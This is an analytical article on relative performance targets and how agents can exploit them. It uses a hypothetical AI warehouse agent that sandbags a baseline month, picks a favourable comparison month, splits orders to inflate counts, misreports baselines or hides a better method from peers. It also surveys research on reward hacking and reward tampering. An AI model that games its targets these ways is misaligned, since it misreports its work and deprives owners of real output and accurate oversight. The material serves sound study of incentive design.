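# Relative Improvement Targets and the Incentive to Manipulate Baselines and Measurements

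## Targets stated as a percentage gain, and the four ways to meet them

A relative target is a goal for the difference or ratio between an outcome and a reference value, called the baseline. Governments promise to cut emissions by a quarter from their 2010 level, sales teams aim for 10% more than last year, and engineers try to make a program run twice as fast as the current version. An absolute target is a goal for the level itself, such as zero net emissions, two million in sales, or a program that finishes within a second.

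Three things enter the score on a relative target. The outcome, Y, is what the agent achieves in the target period, where an agent is any person, firm or computer program that chooses actions. The baseline, B, is the reference value. The measurement frame, M, comprises the units, definitions, instruments and scope that turn events into the numbers Y and B. For a percentage gain the score is

G = (Y − B) / B = Y/B − 1, with both Y and B measured in M.

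The agent meets a 20% target when G is at least 0.20, or equivalently when Y is at least 1.2 × B. An absolute target requires only that Y reach some level L, also measured in M. When the aim is to reduce something, such as emissions or running time, the signs reverse and a high baseline helps the agent instead of a low one.

Once B is known and nobody can change it, the two kinds of target coincide, since "20% above 1,000" is just another way to write "1,200". GHG Protocol's *Mitigation Goal Standard*, a rulebook for governments that set climate goals, allows for exactly this conversion. The United Kingdom made one in practice. Its Climate Change Act of 2008 originally aimed at emissions at least 80% below the 1990 level by 2050, and the government worked towards that through fixed budgets: 3,018 million tonnes for 2008–12, 2,782 million for 2013–17, and so on down. A relative target therefore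 differs in substance from an absolute one only while somebody can still influence, choose or recompute the baseline. (Emissions accountants sometimes use "absolute goal" for a cut from a base year, because it limits total emissions and not emissions per unit of GDP. By the definition above, such a goal is relative.)

A baseline can come from the agent's own earlier behaviour (a lagging baseline), the results of other agents (a peer baseline), or an estimate of what would have happened without the agent or its action (a counterfactual baseline).

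### Four routes to 20%

Suppose an AI agent manages a warehouse that ships 1,000 orders a day, and the owner tells it to raise this by 20% over last month. The owner wants *improvement*, where the agent finds a quicker way to pack, for example, and ships 1,200 orders a day.

*Baseline manipulation* doesn't require packing to improve. If the owner repeats the instruction every month, the agent knows during March that March will be the baseline for April. It can ship 833 orders a day in March, go back to 1,000 in April and report a gain of 20%. *Baseline selection* changes only which month is used for comparison. February was slow, at 820 orders a day, so an ordinary 1,000 is a gain of 22% over February. The last way is a *change of the measurement frame*. The agent packs 250 of the day's 1,000 orders in two boxes instead of one, counts parcels instead of orders, and reports 1,250 against 1,000.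 Splitting an order raises the total only when parcels are counted. Recounting March in parcels would not expose this, because every order in March went out in a single box.

Improvement gives customers 200 more orders a day. The other routes give them nothing, and baseline manipulation leaves them with 167 fewer orders a day throughout March. An agent can also combine routes. If it holds the baseline down to 916 orders a day and then ships 1,100, it reports the same 20% gain, but only half of that gain is real. Such mixed cases are harder to spot than pure ones.

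An absolute target of 1,200 orders a day would rule out two of these methods, because it has no baseline to lower or choose. It would not fix the problem with the parcels, because any target based on a count has the weaknesses of the counting method.

### Why people use relative targets all the same

An owner with one warehouse that ships 300 orders a day and another that ships 40,000 can ask each for 5% more, whereas any single level would be trivial for one and hopeless for the other. Nor does the owner have to know what is achievable. To rank managers by their gains, or to pay them in proportion, takes only last month's records. (A fixed threshold such as 20% does carry a guess about what is possible, though a cruder one than an absolute level needs.)

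Relative targets can also adjust for shocks that hit everyone, provided the shock affects the baseline too. If a port strike cuts trade by 30%, a well-run warehouse drops from 1,000 orders a day to 700. It misses an absolute target, and it also misses a target set relative to last month, because last month's figure predates the strike. But it still compares well with other warehouses affected by the strike. A counterfactual baseline can also adjust for shocks. Under the *Mitigation Goal Standard*, a government may use a "dynamic" baseline scenario, which it recalculates when outside drivers such as GDP or energy prices change, so that the gap between actual and baseline emissions more closely reflects its own effort.

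With a dynamic baseline, the permitted level of emissions remains uncertain until late in the period, and the recalculations require data and skilled staff. A projection fixed at the start avoids both problems, but GHG Protocol warns that it may lead to less realistic assumptions, chosen to make the goal easier to reach. A baseline that responds to circumstances tends to be fairer to the agent but also easier for the agent to manipulate, because somebody has to keep estimating it.

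### Rewards, proxies and Goodhart's law

Much of the research on how agents exploit their scores comes from reinforcement learning, a method of training computer programs by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on its observations, and training adjusts the policy to maximize total reward over time. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a home robot that receives positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it.

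Designers have to supply the reward function, the formula or program that computes this number. Games come with one in the form of a score, but Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that most real tasks do not, because the objective exists only in the user's intentions. Designers therefore use a proxy, a measurable quantity they hope will stand in for what they want. For a tidy house, the proxy might be the amount of visible clutter, which a robot can reduce by pushing things under the table.

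Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call a reward misspecified whenever the proxy fails to preserve the order in which the true objective ranks outcomes. The percentage gain G fails to preserve that order in the warehouse. The owner would rather have 1,200 orders a day after a month at 1,000 than 1,000 after a month at 800, but the first scores 20% and the second 25%.

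Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for control purposes. FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law* quotes the usual wording, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote in 1997: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The regressional form involves no cheating. When a proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, selecting on it yields less of the goal than the proxy suggests. Among a hundred warehouses, the largest gains will go partly to those that happened to have a bad baseline month. In the extremal form, strong optimization pushes the agent into a range where the old correlation no longer holds. *The Strong, Weak and Benign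 Goodhart's law* (2025) sets out formal conditions under which the goal falls to its minimum as the proxy rises, and others under which it rises to its maximum along with the proxy. A relative target puts pressure on both the baseline and the later measurement, so last month's shipments are no longer a plain record once someone's score depends on them.

### Reward hacking and reward tampering

Reward hacking means obtaining a high score in any way the designer did not intend. Researchers have treated it as a practical safety problem for a decade, according to *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026). *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) calls it a major problem in machine learning systems now in production.

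Within this broad class, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish reward tampering, in which the agent inappropriately influences the process that computes its reward. They exclude cases where the agent games an unchanged reward function. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) gives an example of each. A program trained on a boat-racing game circled the checkpoints for points and never finished the course, which is gaming because it left the scoring rule alone. Tampering is like an employee breaking into the payroll system and adding a zero to their monthly salary, and language models have done the equivalent in experiments. Usage varies between authors, however. Wang and colleagues first list "reward tampering" among the synonyms and related terms for reward hacking, then use it for one narrow type.

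Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with a reward function from tampering with its input. They illustrate both with an agent on a small grid that should carry diamonds, and not rocks, to a goal area. In the first version, special tiles switch the reward for each object between −1 and +1. The agent that maximizes its observed reward steps on the tiles until rocks and diamonds both count +1, then collects everything. In the second version, the agent can add fake diamonds to its own field of view, and the unchanged reward function counts them.

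In the warehouse, B corresponds to those tiles because it is a setting in the formula Y/B − 1 that the agent's behaviour can change. Whether holding back in March counts as tampering depends on what the owner assumed. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent tampers with its reward function if it influences that function by breaking a condition the designer relied on. If the owner assumed that March would be a month of ordinary work, the agent broke such a condition and so tampered. If the owner instead regarded the formula as fixed and the March shipments as just another part of the task, the same conduct would be gaming. Everitt and colleagues accept this consequence. One cannot tell from a standard model of the environment whether tampering took place until somebody specifies which part of it is the reward function and what conditions should hold.

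The other routes divide the same way. An agent is gaming the target if it picks February when the instructions left the month open, and tampering if it overwrites the owner's choice of March. Splitting orders is gaming if the owner's system already counts parcels, but rewriting the system to count parcels is tampering. The four routes describe which of Y, B and M changed, while the distinction between gaming and tampering describes how the agent changed it. Whether the agent had any reason to do so is a separate question that depends on whether its actions can affect the baseline and whether the baseline can affect its score.

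### Borderline cases

Baseline manipulation means acting to make the baseline, B, more favourable than it would have been with accurate records and ordinary work. Without that reference point, the definition would include some honest acts. Suppose that last month a faulty scanner counted 80 orders a day twice, so the recorded baseline of 1,000 should have been 920. The agent reports the error, the owner corrects the record, and output of 1,000 now shows a gain of 8.7% instead of none. The agent's report moved the baseline in the agent's favour, but only by restoring the accurate record that the owner relied on.

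Accountants who track corporate emissions routinely meet this case. Open Risk Manual's *Base Year GHG Emissions* summarizes the rules, under which a company recalculates its base year when it discovers significant errors and must do so consistently, for both increases and decreases. University of Waterloo's *Base Year and Base Year Emissions* states that real growth or decline of the business is not a reason to recalculate. Consistency matters because reporting only some errors can distort the baseline. Suppose the scanner also missed 80 other orders a day, so that the two errors cancelled out and 1,000 was correct. An agent that reports only the double counting says nothing false, but it lowers the baseline to 920. A single correction isn't enough to judge whether the agent was honest, because that also depends on which errors it looked for and which it found but did not report.

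A change of definition can also be justified. If the warehouse starts to sell furniture that ships in several boxes, orders may no longer reflect the work done, and the owner may sensibly switch to parcels. The comparison is then valid only if B and Y are both counted in parcels. Suppose 1,000 orders made 1,300 parcels both last month and this month. Counting both months in parcels gives a gain of zero, while comparing 1,300 parcels with 1,000 orders gives a spurious 30%. GHG Protocol (2025) accordingly expects companies to recalculate a base year after events including changes of method, structural changes and errors. Everitt and colleagues' account of input tampering allows the relation between the world and its measurement to vary within an intended range, as when a robot turns its head and its camera sees something else, and treats only changes beyond that range as tampering. Furniture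 that ships in several boxes is within the range, but boxes that the agent split to raise the count are outside it.

Recounting requires old data, which may be missing. In December 2025, members of the group revising GHG Protocol's standard for companies were still divided over parts of this problem, according to *Corporate Standard Technical Working Group, Subgroup 1, Meeting #11* (2025). One option was to estimate the old figure from a reliable recent year, scaled by a proxy such as revenue. Every such estimate brings back some discretion over B, even where the new definition is plainly better.

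The third case is a baseline that falls by accident. A flood closes the warehouse for six of the thirty days in the baseline month, the average drops from 1,000 orders a day to 800, and a return to normal then counts as a 25% gain. The score is as wrong a measure of improvement as if somebody had manipulated the baseline. The *Mitigation Goal Standard* advises against base years with uncharacteristically high or low emissions, and recommends averaging over several years where emissions fluctuate considerably. If an agent knows about the flood and proposes that month anyway when others are available, the case is no longer an accident but baseline selection.

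An agent that saw the water rising and left the pumps off is harder to classify, because the shipping records look the same whatever its reason. If it would have neglected the pumps in any month, the low baseline is a by-product of bad management, but leaving them off because that month would set the baseline is manipulation by omission.

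## What percentages reward: the arithmetic of ratios, zeros and units

An agent can raise the percentage gain G = Y/B − 1 through the outcome or through the baseline, but a unit is rarely worth the same on both sides. With Y and B both positive, the partial derivatives of G give the value of a small change:

- one more unit of outcome raises G by 1/B
- one unit less of baseline raises G by Y/B², which is Y/B times as much

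Once the outcome exceeds the baseline, lowering the baseline by one unit increases the percentage gain more than raising the outcome by one unit. With a baseline B of 100 and an outcome Y of 120, the gain is 20%. Raising the outcome by ten units makes the gain 30% (130/100), while lowering the baseline by ten units makes it 33.3% (120/90). For a change of d units, lowering the baseline has the larger effect whenever Y is greater than B − d. Even an agent that has made no progress would therefore report a larger gain by lowering the baseline ten units (11.1%) than by raising the outcome ten units (10%).

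Y/B also determines how much outcome a unit of baseline is worth. An agent with a 20% target needs Y to reach 1.2 × B, so each unit it takes off the baseline lowers the outcome it needs by 1.2 units. This is why the warehouse agent could ship 167 fewer orders a day in March instead of 200 more in April. More ambitious targets increase this reduction, to 2 units for doubling and 10 for tenfold growth. If the target is a plain difference, such as 20 units more than last month, each unit off the baseline lowers the required outcome by only one unit.

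For reductions the order reverses. The score is now (B − Y)/B, and Y is the smaller number. With B = 100 and Y = 80, ten units less of outcome give a 30% cut and ten units more of baseline give 27.3%. The deeper the cut, the less the baseline matters. For a country whose emissions are 80% below the base year, one tonne off current emissions is worth five tonnes added to the baseline. A target of 100% does not depend on the baseline at all, since only an outcome of zero meets it. (These rates leave out cost. Five tonnes of padding in an old inventory may well be cheaper than one tonne of real cuts.)

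In both cases a unit is worth more on whichever number is smaller, and expressing the score differently does not change this. Tornqvist, Vartia and Vartia (1980), in *How Should Relative Changes Be Measured?*, listed ten ways to express a relative change and showed that any unit-independent measure must be a function of the ratio Y/B alone. Every smooth, steadily rising or falling function of Y/B has the same exchange rate between baseline and outcome. One example is speedup, the baseline's running time divided by the new program's. If the baseline takes 100 seconds and the new program takes 50, cutting another ten seconds from the new program raises the speedup from 2 to 2.5, while slowing the baseline by ten seconds raises it only to 2.2.

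### Round trips that pay

Many targets repeat, with each period's outcome serving as the next period's baseline. Suppose output falls from 100 to 50 and then returns to 100. The percentage changes are −50% and +100%, which add up to +50%, although output is back where it started. The sum is also +50% if output first rises from 100 to 200 and then returns to 100.

No round trip of this kind can total less than zero. Let the levels be x₀, x₁, …, xₙ, all positive, with xₙ = x₀, and let rᵢ = xᵢ/xᵢ₋₁ be the ratio at step i. The ratios multiply to 1, because every level appears once on top and once underneath. By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, the average of n positive numbers is at least the nth root of their product, so

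(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)/n ≥ (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n) = 1.

The ratios therefore add up to at least n, and the percentage changes, each equal to rᵢ − 1, add up to at least zero. They total exactly zero only if every ratio equals 1, meaning the level never changed.

Adding up percentage changes rewards volatility itself. If output dips by a fraction d and then fully recovers, the changes sum to d²/(1 − d), which is about 1% for a dip of a tenth, 50% for a dip of a half, and 810% for a dip of nine tenths. An agent that alternates between 100 and 50 collects 250 percentage points over ten periods, while an agent that grows by 20% in every period collects 200 and ends with about six times its original output. The swings don't have to be planned, since a gamble that is equally likely to double or halve output has an expected percentage change of +25%.

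The gain disappears if the owner multiplies the ratios, or equivalently adds their logarithms, instead of adding the percentages. The log ratio for a step is log(xᵢ/xᵢ₋₁) = log xᵢ − log xᵢ₋₁. Adding these log ratios cancels every intermediate level and leaves log xₙ − log x₀. In natural logarithms, halving scores −0.693 and doubling scores +0.693, so they sum to zero. For small changes, the log ratio is close to the ordinary percentage change. A 5% rise, for example, scores 0.0488.

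Tornqvist and colleagues wanted log ratios to replace percentages altogether, for reasons that had nothing to do with gaming. If one item costs 250 marks and another 200, the dear one costs 25% more but the cheap one only 20% less. Finland had devalued its currency ten times since the Second World War, and people kept confusing the rise in foreign currencies with the smaller fall in the mark. The three economists proved that, apart from constant multiples, the log ratio is the only unit-free measure whose values add up over successive steps. A milder repair is to divide each change by the midpoint of the two levels. This makes a rise and its reversal equal in size, but longer round trips can still pay, as when output falls in one step and recovers in two:

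| Measure, in per cent | 100 to 50 | 50 to 75 | 75 to 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary percentage | −50.0 | +50.0 | +33.3 | +33.3 |
| Change over midpoint | −66.7 | +40.0 | +28.6 | +1.9 |
| Log ratio × 100 | −69.3 | +40.5 | +28.8 | 0.0 |

Absolute changes also sum to zero when a quantity returns to its starting value, but they depend on the units. *On Absolute and Relative Change* (2020) introduces a family of additive measures that ranges from the absolute change to the log ratio.

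Even with log ratios, the total score depends on the first baseline and the last outcome, so an agent can still raise it by holding output down before the first period or pushing it up briefly before the last measurement. The figures in between cancel only if each period's closing figure is also the next period's opening figure. If an agent ends every period at 100 and persuades the owner to restate that figure as 90 before the next period starts, it scores log(100/90), about 0.105, each time without growing. The owner also has to deduct losses in full, because under a bonus that never falls below zero, the agent earns credit for log 2, about 0.693, every time output halves and recovers.

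### The circling bicycle and potential-based shaping

Reinforcement learning researchers encountered a similar problem when they rewarded progress without penalising setbacks. A learner that receives a reward only at the goal may take very long to find it, so designers add smaller rewards along the way, a technique called reward shaping. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. In effect, its previous position was a lagging baseline, so it could lose ground without penalty and then earn a reward for regaining it.

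Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates this with a few numbers. The bicycle loses 1 point for each step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. The designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step in the right direction. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back still loses 1, so going back and forth earns 1 point per round trip, and with no time limit this eventually earns more than going to the goal. If a step back loses an extra 3 points, the round trip loses 2, as it did before the designer added the bonus.

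The general rule comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, such as a rough estimate of how close it is to the goal. For a move from state s to state s′, the designer adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the ordinary reward. Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent's objective shrinks rewards for every step of delay. With γ = 1, F is simply the rise in potential, and a log score is the case in which Φ is the logarithm of current output.

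When the discount factor γ is below 1, rewarding plain differences in potential lets an agent gain reward by moving to a higher potential and back. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent moves from a potential of 10 to 20 and back to 10. Plain differences give +10 and then −10, but the loss comes a step later and is discounted to −9, so the round trip yields 1. The formula of Ng and colleagues gives 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8, then 0.9 × 10 − 20 = −11, which is discounted to −9.9, for a total of −1.9. An agent that stays at 10 for both steps also receives −1.9 (−1, then −1 discounted to −0.9), so it has no reason to make the trip.

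Over T steps the discounted shaping rewards sum to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), because the intermediate terms cancel, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) sets out. If the task never ends and Φ is bounded, the first term goes to zero and every policy receives the same constant, −Φ(s₀). *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) corrects a common overstatement of this result: single steps around a loop can still have positive shaping rewards, but no policy can raise its total shaping reward by looping.

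Klassen explains the proof using the value of an action, which is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards. Adding F lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action remains the best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that adding a reward of any other form may lead to worse policies unless the designer can assume something further about the task. Ordinary percentage gains do not have the form of F, because differences in potential cancel over an undiscounted cycle and percentage gains do not.

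A poor potential can slow learning, but it does not change which policy is best. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with these extra rewards makes the same updates as one that lacks them but starts from different value estimates, so the potential acts as an initial guess.

The potential can change during training. By Bahrpeyma's account, Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the guarantee still holds if each move subtracts the potential in force at its start and adds the one in force at its end. It fails if someone later recomputes only one of those two figures with new information. The restated record, in which 100 became 90 between periods, fails in a similar way because the figure that ends one period doesn't match the figure that starts the next.

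One condition of potential-based shaping does not carry over to relative targets. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states that in tasks that end after finitely many steps, the potential of every final state must be zero. Otherwise an agent could gain by finishing in a state with a high potential. But if the final potential is zero, the rewards for progress total −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. This is harmless when a separate reward defines the task, but an owner who wants to reward growth needs the final level to count. Potential-based shaping can therefore show an owner how to make round trips unprofitable, but it does not protect against manipulation at the start or end of the period.

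### Baselines at or near zero

As the baseline B approaches zero, the percentage gain's sensitivity to this year's result, 1/B, and its sensitivity to the baseline, Y/B², both grow without limit, and the second grows much faster. A branch that sold 2 machines last year and 6 this year has grown by 200%. One more sale this year would raise that to 250%, while one fewer last year would raise it to 500%. If the branch sold none last year, its percentage gain is undefined.

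Economists meet this problem with outcomes such as earnings, which are zero for many people. They often replace log Y with log(1 + Y), which is defined at zero and close to log Y for large values, and read the result as a percentage. Chen and Roth (2022), in *Logs with zeros?*, proved that this reading is wrong, because if a treatment changes how many people are at zero, a researcher can obtain an average effect of any size by changing the units. When someone's earnings go from 0 to 5 dollars, log(1 + Y) rises by log 6, or 1.79, if earnings are measured in dollars, and by log 501, or 6.22, if they are measured in cents. When earnings go from 100 to 120 dollars, it rises by about 0.18 in either unit.

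This has affected published results. Chen and Roth replicated papers from the *American Economic Review* that used a similar function, and multiplied each outcome by 100, as a switch from dollars to cents would. In half of the papers, the estimated effect changed by more than 100%.

They also proved that when outcomes can be zero, no measure is at once an average of individual effects, independent of the units, and computable from the data researchers have, which never include the same person both with and without the treatment. An owner who has both years' figures for a branch avoids this data problem and can use the midpoint measure, which is defined for a start from zero and does not depend on the units. However, it gives every branch that starts from zero the same score of 200%, whether the branch goes on to sell one machine or a thousand.

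Chen and Roth also discuss dividing the average change by the average baseline. For a chain of shops, that means adding up all sales before computing any percentage. If the chain sold 1,000 machines last year, a branch that goes from 0 to 5 adds half a percentage point to the chain's growth. This keeps small baselines from having an outsized effect on the result, but it no longer gives each branch its own percentage.

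### Which changes of unit alter a percentage

The score log(1 + Y) depends on units because the added 1 is one dollar when Y is measured in dollars and one cent when Y is measured in cents. An ordinary percentage change does not depend on units if the quantity has a true zero. Converting kilograms to pounds multiplies Y and B by the same constant a, which cancels: (aY − aB)/(aB) = (Y − B)/B.

Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by the changes that leave their structure intact. On a ratio scale, such as length, weight or a count, one may only multiply by a constant. On an interval scale, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit temperature, one may also add a constant, because the zero is a convention. On an ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, any change that preserves the order is allowed. (The numbers on football shirts belong to a fourth type,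 nominal scales, where they serve only as labels.)

Percentage changes are meaningful only on ratio scales. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is a 100% increase. In Fahrenheit the same rise is from 50 to 68 degrees, a 36% increase, and on the absolute temperature scale it is about 3.5%. Stevens called it meaningless to say that one Celsius or Fahrenheit reading is twice another. Ratios of differences are the same in both units, so a score that measures the share of a gap closed is too.

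An ordinal scale supports even fewer calculations, because its numbers only show order. A customer rating that goes from 4 to 5 stars has risen by 25%, but if the company numbers the same five grades from 0 to 4, the same change is a 33% rise. Stevens did not want to ban such calculations, since treating ordinal data as ordinary numbers often leads to useful results, but he advised caution about the conclusions.

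Redefining a unit can help meet a percentage target only if the new definition moves the zero, is nonlinear, or applies to just one of the two figures being compared. Otherwise it multiplies both figures by the same constant, which cancels in the ratio. Multiplication by a constant is also the only conversion that leaves every percentage unchanged. If a rule f does this, then f(Y)/f(B) = Y/B for all positive Y and B, and setting B = 1 gives f(Y) = f(1) × Y.

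*Moving the zero.* Subtracting a fixed amount k from both the baseline B and the later figure multiplies the percentage gain by B/(B − k), as long as k is less than B. Suppose a firm's revenue rises from 100 to 110 while its costs stay at 90. Revenue has grown by 10%, but profit has grown by 100%, from 10 to 20. Both percentages are accurate. An agent allowed to choose between the two measures after seeing the results will choose profit in a good year.

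Measuring failures instead of successes also moves the zero and reverses the direction of improvement. When a classifier's accuracy rises from 98% to 99%, accuracy improves by about 1%, while the error rate halves from 2% to 1%. If each error costs the owner money, the halving is the more useful description. But a target to "improve by 20%" means different things for the two measures. Accuracy of 98% can't rise by a fifth, because that would take it to 117.6%, whereas cutting the 2% error rate by a fifth takes only 0.4 percentage points.

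Nonlinear changes of unit alter percentages. A square field whose sides grow by 10% gains 21% in area. Logarithmic scales can shrink the percentage. Halving the power of a 60-decibel sound lowers its level by about 3 decibels, which is a 50% cut in power but only about a 5% cut in decibels. A factory that has to reduce noise by a given percentage would therefore rather report power, and one that must not increase it by more than a given percentage would rather report decibels.

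*One-sided changes.* If only the outcome switches to a new unit, the reported gain is aY/B − 1. With a = 1.25, an unchanged result is reported as a 25% gain, as happened when the warehouse agent compared a count of parcels with a baseline counted in orders. Inflation has the same effect but is easier to miss, because the unit keeps its name. If prices have risen by 10% and a shop sells the same goods as last year, its takings grow by 10%.

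## When an agent has a reason to influence its baseline

Causal influence diagrams let a designer check on paper whether an agent's actions can affect its baseline and whether the baseline can affect its score. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) used them to work out which parts of the world a system may try to influence when trained to maximize an objective. Researchers still use them, for instance in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026).

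A diagram consists of nodes joined by arrows. Squares are the agent's decisions, diamonds are the scores whose sum it maximizes, and circles are everything else. An arrow into a circle or diamond means one variable can affect another. A dotted arrow into a square means the agent knows the value of the node the arrow started from when it decides. The arrows never form a loop, so an activity that repeats needs new nodes for each period.

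When the warehouse owner asks for 20% more in April than in March, the main arrows are:

March effort → March shipments → baseline B → April score

April effort → April shipments Y → April score

A dotted arrow also runs from March shipments to April effort, because the agent knows the March figure when April begins. The measurement frame M has arrows to both B and Y. If the agent can change how the owner counts orders, another arrow runs from the agent's decisions to M.

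### The path criterion

In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. Because effects travel only along the arrows, influencing B can be an instrumental goal only if B lies on a directed path from one of the agent's decisions to its reward. In the warehouse, B lies on the path from March effort to the April score, so the diagram does not rule out baseline manipulation. If the agent takes over on 1 April, its first decision is April effort. No arrows lead from April effort to B, so the agent cannot gain by influencing B.

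The new agent would still benefit from a lower baseline. Everitt, Carey and colleagues call this the value of control. They distinguish it from an instrumental control incentive, which also requires that the agent's decision can affect the variable. An earlier definition lacked this requirement, and *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticizes it for including events that an agent cannot feasibly bring about.

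An agent can also affect its baseline without having a reason to influence it. If an agent earns a flat rate per order, every order it ships in March raises its April baseline, but the baseline has no effect on its pay.

The formal definition isolates the effect a decision has through one variable. Let U be the total score, and let U(X_d) be the score if only X responded to a different decision d. An instrumental control incentive on X exists if, given what the agent knows, the expected values of U(X_d) and U differ under every optimal policy. Suppose an agent would ship 1,000 orders a day in both March and April, but holding back in March would have lowered the baseline to 833. If only the baseline changes to 833 and the rest of March stays the same, April's gain rises from zero to 20%, so control of the baseline matters to this agent.

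Everitt and colleagues show that if every path from a variable to the reward passes through the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence the variable is to make it more informative. For example, an agent that uses March's shipment figure only to plan April's staffing has a reason to keep that figure accurate. If the figure also enters the score directly, the agent may have other reasons to influence it.

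### What a path does not prove

A diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot show that one exists, because an arrow means only that one variable may depend on another. Suppose the owner rounds March's shipments to the nearest thousand before using them as the baseline. The arrow from shipments to baseline is still there, but shipping 833 orders a day instead of 1,000 still gives a baseline of 1,000, so holding back achieves nothing.

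No other way of reading the arrows would remove this limit. Everitt, Carey and colleagues proved that for every diagram with a path from decision through X to score, some set of numerical relationships fits the diagram and creates the incentive. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) derives a similar criterion for intention. An agent cannot cause the outcome at all without a path, and whenever there is one, we can construct a case in which the agent's score depends entirely on that outcome.

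An agent has a reason to influence its baseline only if one of its actions can move the baseline far enough to change its score. Under the rounding rule, no available action moved it that far.

It also needs foresight, or something with the same effect. Everitt and colleagues expect instrumental goals to matter mainly for systems capable enough to use them, though they doubt that this always takes advanced causal reasoning. A program trained over thousands of pairs of months could learn to ship less in March because doing so had raised its total reward, even if it had no internal notion of a baseline. But *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out that an incentive has no effect on behaviour if it does not enter the agent's decision problem, however people describe it. For example, a memo about next month's target does not affect an agent that never reads it and whose training rewards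 each month separately.

Finally, the agent must gain more from influencing the baseline than it loses. Suppose the warehouse agent earns one point per order, plus a bonus for meeting April's target, which it can reach only by holding back in March. If it cuts March from 1,000 orders a day to 833, it loses 167 × 31 = 5,177 points. Holding back is worthwhile for a bonus of 6,000 points but not for one of 4,000. If there is a one in four chance that the owner notices and withholds the 6,000, the bonus is worth 4,500 on average, and the agent does better to work normally. The diagram is the same in all these cases, and Everitt, Carey and colleagues acknowledge that it can't be used to compare the strength of incentives.

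Experiments can fill part of this gap. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) describes a benchmark that gives language-model agents two versions of a task. The agent is allowed to take a certain action in both versions, but the action helps it finish the task in only one. If the agent behaves differently between versions, this shows that the action's usefulness affects its behaviour. The same design would suit baselines if the agent could edit a reference figure in both versions but the figure counted towards its score in only one.

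A causal diagram can reliably rule out an incentive only if the designer knows the causal relationships. If they leave out an arrow, they may overlook an incentive. Everitt, Carey and colleagues add that these relationships often follow directly from how the designer built the agent and its objective. That is reassuring for relationships set by a formula the owner wrote, but less so for those that depend on how customers or competitors behave.

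### Which baselines an agent can reach

*A value fixed before the agent acts* is beyond the agent's influence, unless the agent can get the owner to correct it or use another old figure instead. If a government announces in 2026 that it will measure emissions cuts from 2027 levels, the baseline is not yet fixed, and a factory can still raise it by emitting more in 2027.

An agent has a reason to influence a lagging baseline whenever its objective covers both the period that sets the baseline and the period that uses it. How much the agent should hold back its performance depends on how many periods remain and how much it values them.

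An agent can also influence *a peer baseline*, even though it does not produce the other results. Its own result may be included in the average. If ten warehouses each ship 1,000 orders a day and one of them reaches 1,200, the average rises to 1,020 and the reported lead is 17.6%. Leaving that warehouse out of its own baseline restores the full 20%. An agent could also lower its peers' results by sending them the awkward orders or borrowing their best staff. If its quicker packing method would bring every warehouse up to 1,200, sharing it would erase the agent's lead, so a peer baseline gives the agent a reason to keep the method secret. Doing so takes no effort and leaves no trace in the agent's own records, but the owner loses the 1,800 extra orders a day that the other nine warehouses could have shipped.

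An agent is unable to manipulate a *counterfactual baseline* only if it cannot influence the estimate. It has no influence over an estimate that an analyst computes once, from data that predate the agent. But if the analyst updates the estimate every month from recent shipments, the agent's past conduct affects it.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues discuss a similar problem with a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The system may have an incentive to change users' opinions, perhaps by stirring strong emotions, because emotional users may be easier to predict. They suggest rewarding the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts, instead of actual clicks. This removes the incentive only if the model predicts what the original user would click. The incentive returns if the model learns from users whom earlier posts have already changed.

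A counterfactual can also describe what would have happened if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy. Everitt and colleagues analyse an agent that maximizes the reward function its user would have arrived at in that case. Under their assumptions, the agent's only remaining reason to influence the actual reward function is to learn more about the hypothetical one. That is usually welcome, though they note that an agent could seek information in bad ways, such as forcefully interrogating the user.

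An agent can influence a *self-reported baseline* most directly, because its score depends on the number it reports. To lower a lagging baseline by 167 orders a day, it has to ship 167 fewer orders a day, but it can lower a self-reported one by the same amount just by entering 833 instead of 1,000, with no penalty unless somebody checks. The agent can't change the true past figure, but the formula uses the reported one.

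### The baseline in policy-gradient training

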